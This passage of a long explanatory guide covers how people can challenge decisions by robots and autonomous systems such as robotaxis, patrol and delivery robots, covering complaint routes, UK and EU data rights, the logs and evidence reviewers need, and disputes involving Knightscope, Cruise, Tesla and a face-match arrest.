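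After the trip, it is less clear where to write. Waymo's *How can we help you?* page has forms for lost property, refunds, collisions, trip feedback and privacy requests, but none for contesting a decision. A rider whose account Waymo has closed would have to use the chat, the phone line or the privacy form. They should ask for a human to review the decision in the first sentence, because the message could otherwise easily be handled as a refund request.

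### The passer-by's problem

A passer-by has no account, booking or receipt, and the operator often doesn't know their name. After a Starship delivery robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, a Starship employee had to ask the police for her details. He wanted to offer her insurance information and "promo codes", according to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. An operator would have the same difficulty telling a stranger that its robot had flagged them, although this case involved a collision rather than a decision about a person.

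A passer-by who complains may first have to hand over more personal information, even where an operator has a form for strangers, as Waymo does. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photo of himself. Facewatch told the BBC that the law required "appropriate identity checks" before it could disclose sensitive information, and told The Independent that it deletes such material once people have proved who they are. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected that innocent people must "hand over even more personal data just to discover what they're accused of".

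Without an identity check, a stalker could ask for video of someone else. But an organisation should request only what it needs to confirm who someone is, in proportion to the data it holds, according to the ICO's guidance *Right to restrict processing*, which the regulator is revising. A passport is little help if the robot never recorded the person's name. A patrol robot's operator could usually find the right person from the time, the place, a description of their clothes and a photograph. The operator could then review the case internally, and do a stricter check only if the person wanted a copy of the video.

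### How long the answer takes, and how long the video lasts

Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person and explain why within the first month. Under the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, if the organisation asks for proof of identity, the month starts only when the proof arrives. The EU has the same basic time limit, which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* explains for requests to see one's data.

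Some companies answer much sooner. On 6 August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold because of an alleged incident earlier that week. He heard the next day that they had wrongly removed him, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

A robot's video may be deleted before the operator answers a request, unless somebody has saved a copy elsewhere. Knightscope keeps raw video on its security robots for at most 30 days before overwriting it. The company promises to answer privacy requests within 45 days, but can extend that by another 45. Even if someone writes on the day of the incident, the answer may come 15 days after the video is overwritten, or 60 days after if Knightscope uses the extension.

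Other operators give no fixed period. Waymo keeps data for as long as it considers necessary for purposes such as resolving disputes and conducting investigations. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Policy* for its delivery robots similarly ties retention to legal and contractual requirements and the need to defend claims. A prompt complaint gives such a company a reason to keep the video. Even a same-day request may be too late with some robots. Starship's *What can we help you with?* page says that high-resolution images from autonomous driving generally stay on the robot only very briefly, and that remote assistants see a lower-resolution feed that obscures people's identities.

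In the UK, the best legal tool is the right to restrict processing, in Article 18 of the UK GDPR. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can require the organisation to store the data without otherwise using them while it checks. They can also require it to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Deletion counts as processing, so a restriction also stops the organisation from erasing the video. The request can be spoken, and any employee can receive it, so a rider could make it during a support call, though it is wise to repeat it in writing.

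The right has two practical weaknesses. First, the organisation has up to a month to comply, which in a 31-day month is too long if the video is kept for only 30 days. The request should therefore give the video's deletion date, if the person knows it. Second, a strict restriction could make the operator hesitate to show the video to its own reviewer. The person can avoid this by consenting to its use for the review.

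Americans generally have fewer rights to rely on. Waymo's help page offers restriction only to people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A rider in Phoenix can ask Waymo to keep a video but cannot use Article 18 to require it. Riders in states that let them have data deleted could lose the evidence that a flag was false if they ask for deletion before the review is over.

### While the case is open

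While a review is pending, an operator has to decide whether to restore the person's access, suspend the flag, or leave the decision in place.

Restoring access makes sense when it would do little harm even if the robot was right, or when someone can quickly check the disputed fact. A rider locked out by the age check could get his account back as soon as an agent has seen his passport, even if finding out why the software misjudged him takes weeks. Reopening the account without any check is riskier because it could put a child alone in a car, against California's rules.

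Suspending a flag means keeping the record but not acting on it. The ICO recommends restricting data automatically while an organisation checks whether the data is accurate. The organisation must also normally tell anyone it has shared the data with about the restriction. A warehouse supervisor would keep the robot's log of a worker stepping into its lane but not count it towards a warning. A site that had reported someone to the police for trespassing would tell them that it had restricted the report because he disputed it. Suspending a flag carries little risk if the robot still stops for anyone in its way, but it is harder to justify when the flag is the only warning other people would get.

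The case for leaving a decision in place is strongest when the alleged danger is serious. The gun in San Mateo turned out to be a toy, but Gault writes that in September another Waymo carrying two juvenile passengers detected an assault rifle in the car, pulled over and called the police. An operator that ignored every disputed weapon flag until a review was complete would eventually ignore a real rifle. UK law still lets an organisation use restricted data to protect someone else's rights or for reasons of important public interest.

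But a serious accusation also does more harm if it is false. After Scalia's call, Waymo used trip data to identify the rider associated with the gun and took what it called appropriate action. If it suspended an account, the account holder might reply that a friend had taken the ride, or that the gun was already in the car. Waymo could reasonably keep the account closed while it checked, but it should check within days, because a person who may have done nothing wrong can't use the account in the meantime.

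After Arnold's removal, Sainsbury's switched off face matching in that store while it investigated, even though it blamed "human error" and Facewatch said its technology was "not at fault", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Switching off the system protects everyone else from the same mistake, but also removes whatever protection it gave staff and customers. A robotaxi company would be unlikely to withdraw its cars over one misjudged rider, but it could stop closing accounts automatically until it understood the error.

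Whatever the operator chooses, it should tell the person and update the robot. Otherwise, a man who believes a site has lifted his ban may walk back into the courtyard and be reported again.

### A model request

This version is for a passer-by in the UK. A rider would add the trip details and the email address on the account, and someone outside the UK would leave out the reference to Article 18.

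> I am asking for a human to review a decision and for you to keep the records of it. On [date] at about [time], at [exact place], your robot [number or description] [refused me entry / told me to leave / reported me]. I was wearing [clothes] and attach a photograph. I believe the decision was wrong because [reason]. Please have someone with the power to change the decision review it together with my evidence, and tell me what the robot recorded about me, whether anyone checked this before acting on it, and whether you used information from another organisation. Please keep these records unaltered until the review and any legal claim are over: all video, sound and other sensor data from ten minutes before the incident to ten minutes after it; the event log (the robot's time-stamped record of what it detected, decided and did); the label and score the software gave me, the threshold, and the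 rule it applied; the software version and settings in use at the time; all messages and calls about the incident, including any with me; and any report you sent to others, with the names of those who received it. Under Article 18 of the UK GDPR, please restrict any other use of these records. I consent to your using them for this review. Until you have decided, please do not act on the robot's report, and please tell everyone who has received it that I dispute it. If another organisation holds any of these records, please forward this request to it today and tell me its name.

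## What evidence the reviewer needs

The evidence file contains the records listed in the model request and statements from the affected person and any witnesses. Without it, a reviewer has only the robot's report, perhaps a line such as "trespasser, north courtyard, 21:14", and little way to check it.

In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) distinguish between explaining a decision and contesting it. An explanation describes how the software reached its output, while a contest is about whether the decision followed the applicable rules. To judge that, a reviewer needs the system's inputs and the "state of the world" at the time. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority cleared the airline, partly because Lufthansa could show that its cheaper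 seats had already sold out, which nobody could have learned from the algorithm alone. For a patrol robot, the equivalent facts include the site's opening hours and the names of people with permission to be there.

### What the sensors captured

Camera video is usually the best evidence of what someone looked like and did. It may show that the supposed trespasser was watering the plants, but not what happened outside the frame. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is better evidence of where he stood, but it shows a body only as a cloud of points, so it can rarely establish who someone was. Audio can settle what a robot told someone to do and what the person answered, but it may not have been recorded, as on a Waymo trip without a support call.

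The reviewer should have the original recordings as well as any clips prepared from them, because compression and cropping lose detail. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research sensor rig designed to record raw data, partly to avoid flaws that processing can introduce.

The recording should also start well before the flag and continue after it. A guard may have waved the man through the gate four minutes before the robot saw him, which could mean he wasn't trespassing. If he left as soon as the robot spoke to him, a ban is harder to justify.

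### Calibration and sensor faults

Calibration establishes how each sensor sits on the robot and how it distorts what it captures. If a knock has turned a camera by one degree, the camera misplaces a person 20 metres away by about 35 centimetres, which may put them on the wrong side of a boundary. Calibration can also change with time and temperature, both of which are on the checklist in *Boxi*. The evidence file should therefore include the last calibration before the incident and the first one after it. If they agree, the camera was probably pointing the right way during the incident. If they differ, the camera moved between the two calibrations, and the reviewer may never be able to tell whether it moved before or after the incident.

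A sensor can also fail without anyone noticing, as happened in a mock investigation at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers. One, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that adds strength to the arms. The other, "Mike", fell and accused Paul of using that strength to push him, which Paul denied.

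Two other volunteers, who had not seen the scuffle, then investigated it using the exoskeleton's data recorder. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which favoured Paul. But a fault had kept it from recording data from his muscle sensors, so the investigators could not confidently say whether he had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. This staged accident closely resembles a disputed safety flag, in which a worker denies an accusation and the machine's data is incomplete, though it was not an appeal.

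The recorder was more useful for a second accident, in which a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. Every reading had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros, so they recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

### Clock errors

A robot's camera, motors and data recorder may each have their own clock, and a small difference between these clocks can change the result of a case.

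Suppose a warehouse robot brakes and flags a worker for being in its lane. The motor log puts the braking at 10:15:03.0. The camera frame stamped with the same time shows her 0.4 metres inside the painted line, walking into the lane at 1.4 metres a second. But the camera's clock is half a second slow, so the frame was taken at 10:15:03.5. She walks 0.7 metres in half a second, so she was still 0.3 metres outside the lane when the robot braked. Perhaps she stepped in because the robot was already stopping. If she had been walking out of the lane instead, the same correction would put her 1.1 metres inside it when the robot braked, which would weaken her case.

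A reviewer can often find a mismatch between two devices' clocks by looking for an event that both devices recorded. When the robot stops, for example, its wheel readings drop to zero and the camera picture stops moving, and the two records should give the same time. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for robots' data recorders, requires each entry about the robot's operation to include both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case they differ. In its worked example, a user's command to the robot has a time almost 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it, presumably because of a typing mistake.

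### Detections, scores and thresholds

The event log should give each detection's label, its score and the threshold the score had to pass. The reviewer can then check whether the software followed its settings and how close the case was. Suppose an age check flags anyone who scores above 0.80 as a minor. A rider who scored 0.81 in three frames out of ninety has a better argument against the flag than one who scored 0.99 throughout, though no score can prove a rider's age.

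In *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*, Gless endorses a distinction she developed with Emily Silverman and Jörg Arnold between raw, processed and evaluative data. In an age check, the camera image would presumably be raw data, the outline the software draws around the passenger processed data, and "probably under 18" evaluative data. Gless points out that established rules exist for proving that a driver was speeding, but not for explaining how a car concluded that its driver was drowsy. A trespassing flag is more like the drowsiness alert than the speed reading, so the reviewer should trace it back to the image and the rule behind it rather than treat it as a measurement.

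### The exact version

Operators can remotely update the software on a whole fleet of robots overnight, so a robot that flagged someone on Monday may work differently when a reviewer examines it on Thursday. If the new software does not flag the person in Monday's video, the update may have fixed a mistake or raised the threshold for flagging. Either way, the result does not show whether the flag was right under Monday's rules. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that reviewers should evaluate the version that made the decision, and that developers can make this possible with version control, the practice of saving every change to a program.

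The evidence file should identify the versions of the program, trained model, settings, map, site rules and any watchlist used in the decision, because any of these can change later. If the site owner marks a public bench as private on Wednesday, a man who sat there on Monday will look like a trespasser on the new map. If part of the decision runs on a company's server, the file should also identify the versions used there.

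A scandal in Denmark shows the harm an unnoticed change can do. Danish prosecutors use phone companies' records as evidence of where people were and whom they called. In 2019, Gless writes, it emerged that some of this data was flawed, partly because certain companies had changed how they processed it without the police knowing. The authorities eventually ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people were released from prison. The case did not involve robots, and most of the errors were human, but an operator could similarly keep relying on a robot's flags after an update had changed what they meant.

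An operator that finds a mistake can use the version record to look for everyone else the same version flagged, including people who never appealed. The record does not show that the version was any good.

### What the robot and its staff did

A robot's log should record both what its software commanded and what its motors, locks and speakers actually did. If an employee can't get through a staff door, the reviewer can then tell whether the robot refused her by never sending the command to unlock, or sent it and the bolt jammed, which calls for a repair more than an appeal. The reviewer can also use movement data to check a complaint that a patrol robot blocked someone's path, though the data can't show how threatening that felt.

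The logs a reviewer needs often exist already because engineers want them. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording a robot's sensors, settings, behaviour and controller throughout each run so that engineers can study failures later. It also says that supervising a robot live is stressful and demands attention. Remote operation is probably similar, so a reviewer should not rely on the operator's memory when there is a recording.

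Messages and calls show who decided what, and when. The Waymo employee in San Mateo reportedly told the teenagers that the car had mechanical trouble, and a recording of the call could show whether the employee said this. The file should also contain the video the remote operator saw, at the same quality. A reviewer who sees sharper video than, say, Starship's remote assistants get might unfairly conclude that an assistant missed something obvious.

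A record of when an agent clicked is also useful. If an officer confirmed a trespass alert two seconds after the video opened, he is unlikely to have considered whether the man had permission to be there. In the UK, the timing is also relevant to whether the officer's part in the decision was meaningful.

### Whether anyone has changed the file

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of a video normally gives it a completely different hash. If the operator computes a video's hash on the night of the incident and sends it to the affected person, anyone can later compute the hash again and check whether the video has changed. A hash stored beside the video on the operator's own computer is much weaker evidence, because an employee who edits the video can also replace the hash.

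Signed logs are harder to tamper with. The robot signs each entry with a secret key, ideally locked inside a chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from that robot and has not changed. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, deleting or rewriting an entry creates a mismatch with the entry that follows. Someone could still delete the most recent entries, so it helps if the robot regularly sends its latest hash to an outside organisation.

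The 2022 draft standard by Winfield and colleagues calls for a "non-cryptographic" hash, which catches accidental damage but is a weak defence against someone who alters an entry deliberately. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a successor for incidents involving several autonomous systems, with certified records and the kind of ledger that blockchains use. Its designers want the same record to support both investigations that avoid blame in order to learn from an accident and findings about who was responsible, and how far. An affected person usually needs the findings about responsibility, as courts and insurers do.

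A valid signature does not guarantee an accurate record, because a robot with a crooked camera will still sign its misleading video. The file should also list everyone who has opened, copied or edited the recordings. Many edits are innocent, such as blurring bystanders' faces, but the reviewer should be able to see the original.

### Why robots save so little

Suppose a robot's sensors produce 100 MB of data a second, another invented figure. Over an eight-hour shift (28,800 seconds), that is 2.88 TB. Ten such robots working one shift a day would produce 864 TB in 30 days. The real rig in *Boxi* produces around 25 GB in ten minutes, or 1.2 TB in eight hours, which is still more than most operators would want to send over a mobile network every day.

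Many robots therefore hold the latest data briefly and save only clips triggered by events such as a detection or hard braking. A 30-second clip from the invented robot takes up 3 GB, so the 20 minutes of data covered by the model request would take up 120 GB. An operator can easily store that for one disputed case if the request arrives before the robot overwrites the data.

Triggered clips can also bias the evidence against the affected person, because the robot saves the moments its software flagged as suspicious. A worker may say that everybody steps into the robot's lane because a pallet blocks the walkway. If the robot did not flag her colleagues, it probably saved no video of them, and she will look like the only offender. An operator could partly correct for this by also saving a few clips from the same place at random times.

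### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should have an equivalent that continuously records data from their sensors and internal systems. They argued that without one, it would be hard to find out why a robot had caused an accident or to hold anyone responsible.

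The 2022 draft standard turned the proposal into a specification for social robots, meaning service robots designed to interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the recorder's memory is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping them.

For someone disputing a robot's decision, the most useful field records the decision and its reason. The draft gives the example of a robot that turns left because it detected an obstacle. A patrol robot could record "told person to leave" with the reason "courtyard closes at 9 pm", and the man on the wall would know which rule to challenge. But the draft makes this field optional, along with the robot's version number and the operator's name. It does require contact details for a responsible person, which would help a passer-by who did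 not know where to complain.

The suggested recording intervals are too long for many disputes. By default, the recorder would save movement data every two seconds and a camera image about every ten. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 14 metres between images and could cross a small courtyard without appearing in any.

The investigators in the exoskeleton exercise also found the data difficult to interpret. They had no exoskeleton expert on their team, and asked for software that could plot the readings over time or play them back. They had mixed views about when to read the log. Reading it before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but they worried that a log can be persuasive but misleading because it contains only part of the story. A reviewer who reads "trespasser detected" before the man's own account could be misled in the same way.

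### IEEE 7001 and recorders in cars

The engineering body IEEE has a broader standard for transparency in autonomous systems, including robots, driverless cars and face recognition. IEEE (2021) lists it as active, and it is free to read. A robot's maker can ignore the standard unless a customer or regulator requires it, because it is not a law.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups of people. Accident investigators get the most information. At level 2 they get a time-stamped log of the robot's inputs, commands and movements. Level 3 adds its main decisions, level 4 adds the reasons for them, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log, which the investigators in Bristol later asked for. Users can get a robot that answers the question "why did you just do that?"

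IEEE 7001 requires much less information for bystanders. At the lowest level, the robot must identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records. A passer-by might therefore learn that a robot had filmed him but not why it had reported him. A maker can also comply by reaching level 1 for only one of the five groups, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing about the log from a statement that a robot "complies with IEEE 7001". The reviewer should ask which level the robot meets for accident investigators.

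IEEE published a standard for car data recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. These recorders are mainly for crashes, so they may not help a reviewer decide whether a driverless car was wrong to end a trip. Even in accidents they have been of limited use. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes accidents in which investigators could tell from driverless cars' simple recorders what had gone wrong but not why, and often got the data only because companies volunteered it. A robotaxi rider will usually need the cabin video and the company's own logs instead.

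### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, applies from 20 January 2027. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the old rules before that date can stay there. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so the regulation will probably matter more for patrol and warehouse robots than for robotaxis.

It requires a machine's control system to allow a log of interventions and of the safety software versions installed after the machine enters the market, for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve must also record data about their safety decisions, and that data must remain available for one year. By comparison, Knightscope keeps its robots' raw video for at most 30 days.

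These periods are long enough for most appeals, but the logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety rules. They are not meant for the affected person. They also cover only safety functions. If a warehouse robot stops because a worker is in its way, the log should include the decision to stop, but it need not include the flag the robot sends to her supervisor. A patrol robot's judgement that someone is trespassing is not a safety function.

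Another provision, more useful to an individual, requires a machine to be able to identify, at all times and in an easily accessible form, the software it needs to operate safely. The text does not reserve this information for authorities, so a site manager or union representative could note the software version on the day of an incident.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates. These are mainly the concerns of engineers and regulators. The aai-institute's *record keeping* guide notes that the Act does not specify what data to record, so a log could comply and still lack the score or image that an affected person needs.

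The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced the match, and who verified the result. These records would help a person whom a robot had wrongly matched. In a case like Warren Rajah's, where Sainsbury's staff confused him with another shopper, the log would show that the matched face wasn't his. Rajah's case involved a fixed camera in London, where the Act does not apply.

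Providers, usually the makers, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short for a worker who first learns at her annual appraisal that she was flagged, though it is enough for a rider who complains within days.

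None of this applies until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 or August 2028. Many robots may be exempt for longer. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI (also on EUR-Lex), if one unit of a type is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the maker can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends the exemption, but it isn't clear which over-the-air updates would count as one.

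The omnibus also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the provisions to carry over, which include the maker's duty to keep logs but not the deployer's. If the Commission adds nothing more, a site that runs a patrol robot might have no duty under these rules to keep the logs it holds, even though it is the organisation most likely to receive the complaint.

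### Recording and the privacy of passers-by

If a patrol robot kept all its video for a year, the footage could clear a man it had wrongly reported, but it would also show thousands of people the robot had never flagged. Aler Tubella and colleagues concede that exhaustive records may conflict with data protection. They suggest that rerunning a decision could reveal some breaches of the rules without a full record of events. That would not help the man if the missing event was a guard giving him permission to be on the wall.

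*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that all three consumer robots it assessed collected more data than they seemed to need. One of them, the Hookii Neomow lawnmower, stored more than 8.4 GB of logs, maps, camera images and other data, and sent data, including its location, without encryption. The lack of encryption harms privacy and also makes the data less reliable as evidence, because someone on the network could alter it before it reached the company.

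A robot that reports people has to record personal data, since the image of the person is often the only evidence for the report. Other robots need to record hardly anything about people. Winfield and colleagues, for example, imagine a hospital vacuum cleaner whose log contains its main decisions but no personal data.

The best compromise is probably to keep different records for different periods. Version numbers, settings and calibration results take up little space and identify almost nobody, so an operator can keep them for years, but it can delete ordinary video within hours or days. When the robot refuses, removes or reports someone, it should automatically save the video from before and after, and the operator should keep that video for as long as anyone can use the decision against the person. If an employer keeps a worker's safety flags for a year but deletes the video after a month,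 a reviewer can no longer check the flags against it. An employer that does not want to store the video for that long should delete the flags too.

This arrangement has a drawback for the affected person, whose video is kept longest. Gless discusses "function creep", the use of a device beyond its original purpose. The cabin video that proves a rider is an adult might also show him smoking. The operator should use the saved video only for the review, but it may be unable to refuse a lawful police order for it.

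## When the operator withholds, loses or selects the records

A robot's operator usually holds nearly all of the evidence file. The operator decides how long to keep each record and which ones to hand over, and the affected person may be unable to tell that something is missing. In each of the four disputes below, one side held records that the other needed, though none of the disputes is an appeal against a robot's decision. In two, a robot injured someone. The others concern a fatal crash in a car with driver assistance and a face match by police.

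### Knightscope and the toddler

On 7 July 2016, a 300-pound Knightscope K5 patrol robot collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His mother, Tiffany Teng, told the TV station ABC7 that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that it "did not stop and it kept moving forward". She said it ran over his right foot, which swelled.

Knightscope gave a different account in a statement reproduced in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). The company said the robot veered left to avoid the boy, but he ran backwards into its front quarter, "at which point the machine stopped and the child fell". It said the robot resumed its patrol only after his guardians had picked him up. As evidence, it said that the sensors registered no vibration alert and that the motors did not fault, which they would have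 done if the robot had met an obstacle.

These readings are weaker evidence than they sound. By Knightscope's own account, the boy ran into the robot without setting off a vibration alert, so the lack of an alert can't rule out a second contact. A toddler's foot may also offer too little resistance to cause a motor fault in such a heavy machine. Knightscope could have checked this by driving the same robot over a dummy foot.

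The wheel readings for those few seconds, matched in time with the robot's video, would probably have settled whether it kept moving. Video from the mall's own cameras, if any covered the spot, would have been better evidence because Knightscope did not control them. The company's statement gave only its conclusions, along with an apology for a "freakish accident" and an invitation to the family to visit its headquarters. It said the family had not replied to its earlier messages. Farber (2016) reports in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* that neither Knightscope nor the mall had responded to ABC7.

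The two sides also gave different accounts of the robot's history. Teng said a security guard had told her that the robot had hurt another child days earlier, while Knightscope said its robots had driven over 25,000 miles "without any reported incidents". Both statements could be true if nobody had reported the earlier accident to the company. To find out whether that accident happened, a reviewer would need the robot's log for that week and an interview with the guard.

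### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes within a day and again on the tenth day. On its form, it asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, reports that Cruise employees left the dragging out of their summary on a video call with NHTSA the next morning, and that the part of the video showing it did not play because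 of technical difficulties. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the ten-day report omitted it as well, and Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November.

Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before filing its first report. According to SFist (2024), the regulator said it "discovered Cruise had omitted details" by watching video it had requested. If Cruise had sent only a clip that ended when the car first stopped, the omission would have been much harder to find. Someone reviewing a robot's decision should watch the whole recording instead of relying on the operator's summary.

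Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a further $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms. Cruise also reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four other reports, all of low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

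The regulator's order established what had happened, but it explicitly creates no rights for third parties, so the woman would have had to seek compensation separately.

### The crash data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. While he was bending down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

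Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. From May 2023 they asked for the car's "snapshot", data that its computer compiles after a crash. Tesla can use a snapshot to make a video of what the software detected. The company said it had found camera video and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

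The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Both sides inspected them together that October. Tesla extracted more logs but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts recovered all the data and found that the car had sent it after the crash to Tesla, which had held it ever since.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how a hacker known as greentheonly found the data. Tesla had proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected because starting it could trigger software updates that put the data at risk. He worked from an exact copy instead and found the data within minutes, marked for deletion.

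The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. An Autopilot engineer's testimony indicated that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the company's central copy. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but saw too little evidence that it had withheld the data on purpose. She declined to rule against Tesla on the whole case or on whether Autopilot was defective, partly because the plaintiffs had the data well before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

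In a separate Florida lawsuit, a judge reached a harsher conclusion in October 2025, finding that Tesla had shown wilful or "deliberate disregard" for orders to disclose test records, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced more than 5,000 pages that March without any of the requested reports, then 123,000 pages in July that included them. A record can be hard to find in a very large delivery, so an operator should tell the reviewer where to find the relevant video and log entries.

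The video made from the recovered snapshot in the Benavides case shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla said an attentive driver would have had time to react. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car had detected these hazards only in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. A robot's log may similarly contain detections that had no effect on what the robot did, so a reviewer has to ask which ones affected the decision.

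In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Its share was about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also supports Tesla's appeal, listed it as pending in August on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

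### The searches that found nothing

An operator can also mislead a reviewer by passing on only the records that support its decision. Robert Dillon accuses police in Florida of doing something similar. He spent a night in jail in August 2024, accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Face-matching software had compared his photograph with images of the suspect and reported "Similarity: 93%", which does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man.

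Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, and Dillon sued in June 2026. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the new allegations his lawyers asked to add on 30 November. Three days after the match, an analyst at the same sheriff's office tried several face-matching programs "with negative results", but nobody sent those results to the police department handling the case. The investigating officer later requested licence-plate records for Dillon's truck and motorcycle around the date of the incident, got no hits, and left the search out of his warrant application. According to the filing, the judge who signed the warrant saw neither result. The city opposes the new complaint, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

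Neither search would have cleared Dillon. He could have travelled in another vehicle, and the face searches may have failed because the image was a phone photograph of a screen, though a poor image is also a reason to distrust the match.

A robot could also select the records automatically. Suppose a patrol robot compares a man's face in 40 video frames with a list of banned people and finds a match in two. If its log keeps only the matches, the reviewer will not know about the other 38 frames. The reviewer should ask for the records of every comparison, including those that found no match.

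The affected person's objections can go missing too. Dillon says he told the officer by phone that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but the investigation file contains no record of the call. If a rider tells a support agent that he is 35, the agent should put that in the evidence file.

### Ways to get the records

The cheapest way to get records is an access request. In the UK and the EU, people can ask for a copy of their personal data and, for solely automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". A request should normally cover the video and the flag, and probably the score. An operator might refuse to provide a software version or a calibration result, arguing that it is not personal data. What the person receives also depends on how well the operator searches. Tesla's search missed data on its own servers, so an operator that finds nothing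 should say where it looked and which identifiers it used.

A regulator can demand records that an individual could not get, and can punish a company for a misleading report. But NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes, so it would not help a rider whose account a robotaxi company has closed. In the UK and the EU, someone who thinks an operator is holding back their personal data can complain to the data protection regulator.

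Courts can order each side to disclose relevant documents, and can penalise a party that fails to. Court-ordered disclosure yields the most records, but it is slow and expensive. The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and did not get the snapshot until October 2024, five and a half years after the crash. Few people would accept that delay and expense over a refused ride. Waymo's American terms require arbitration for most disputes, and the parties in arbitration usually exchange fewer documents than in court.

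Another organisation may have a copy of the records. The Benavides plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. Someone disputing a patrol robot's report should also ask neighbouring shops and witnesses for video.

### What stops people from getting them

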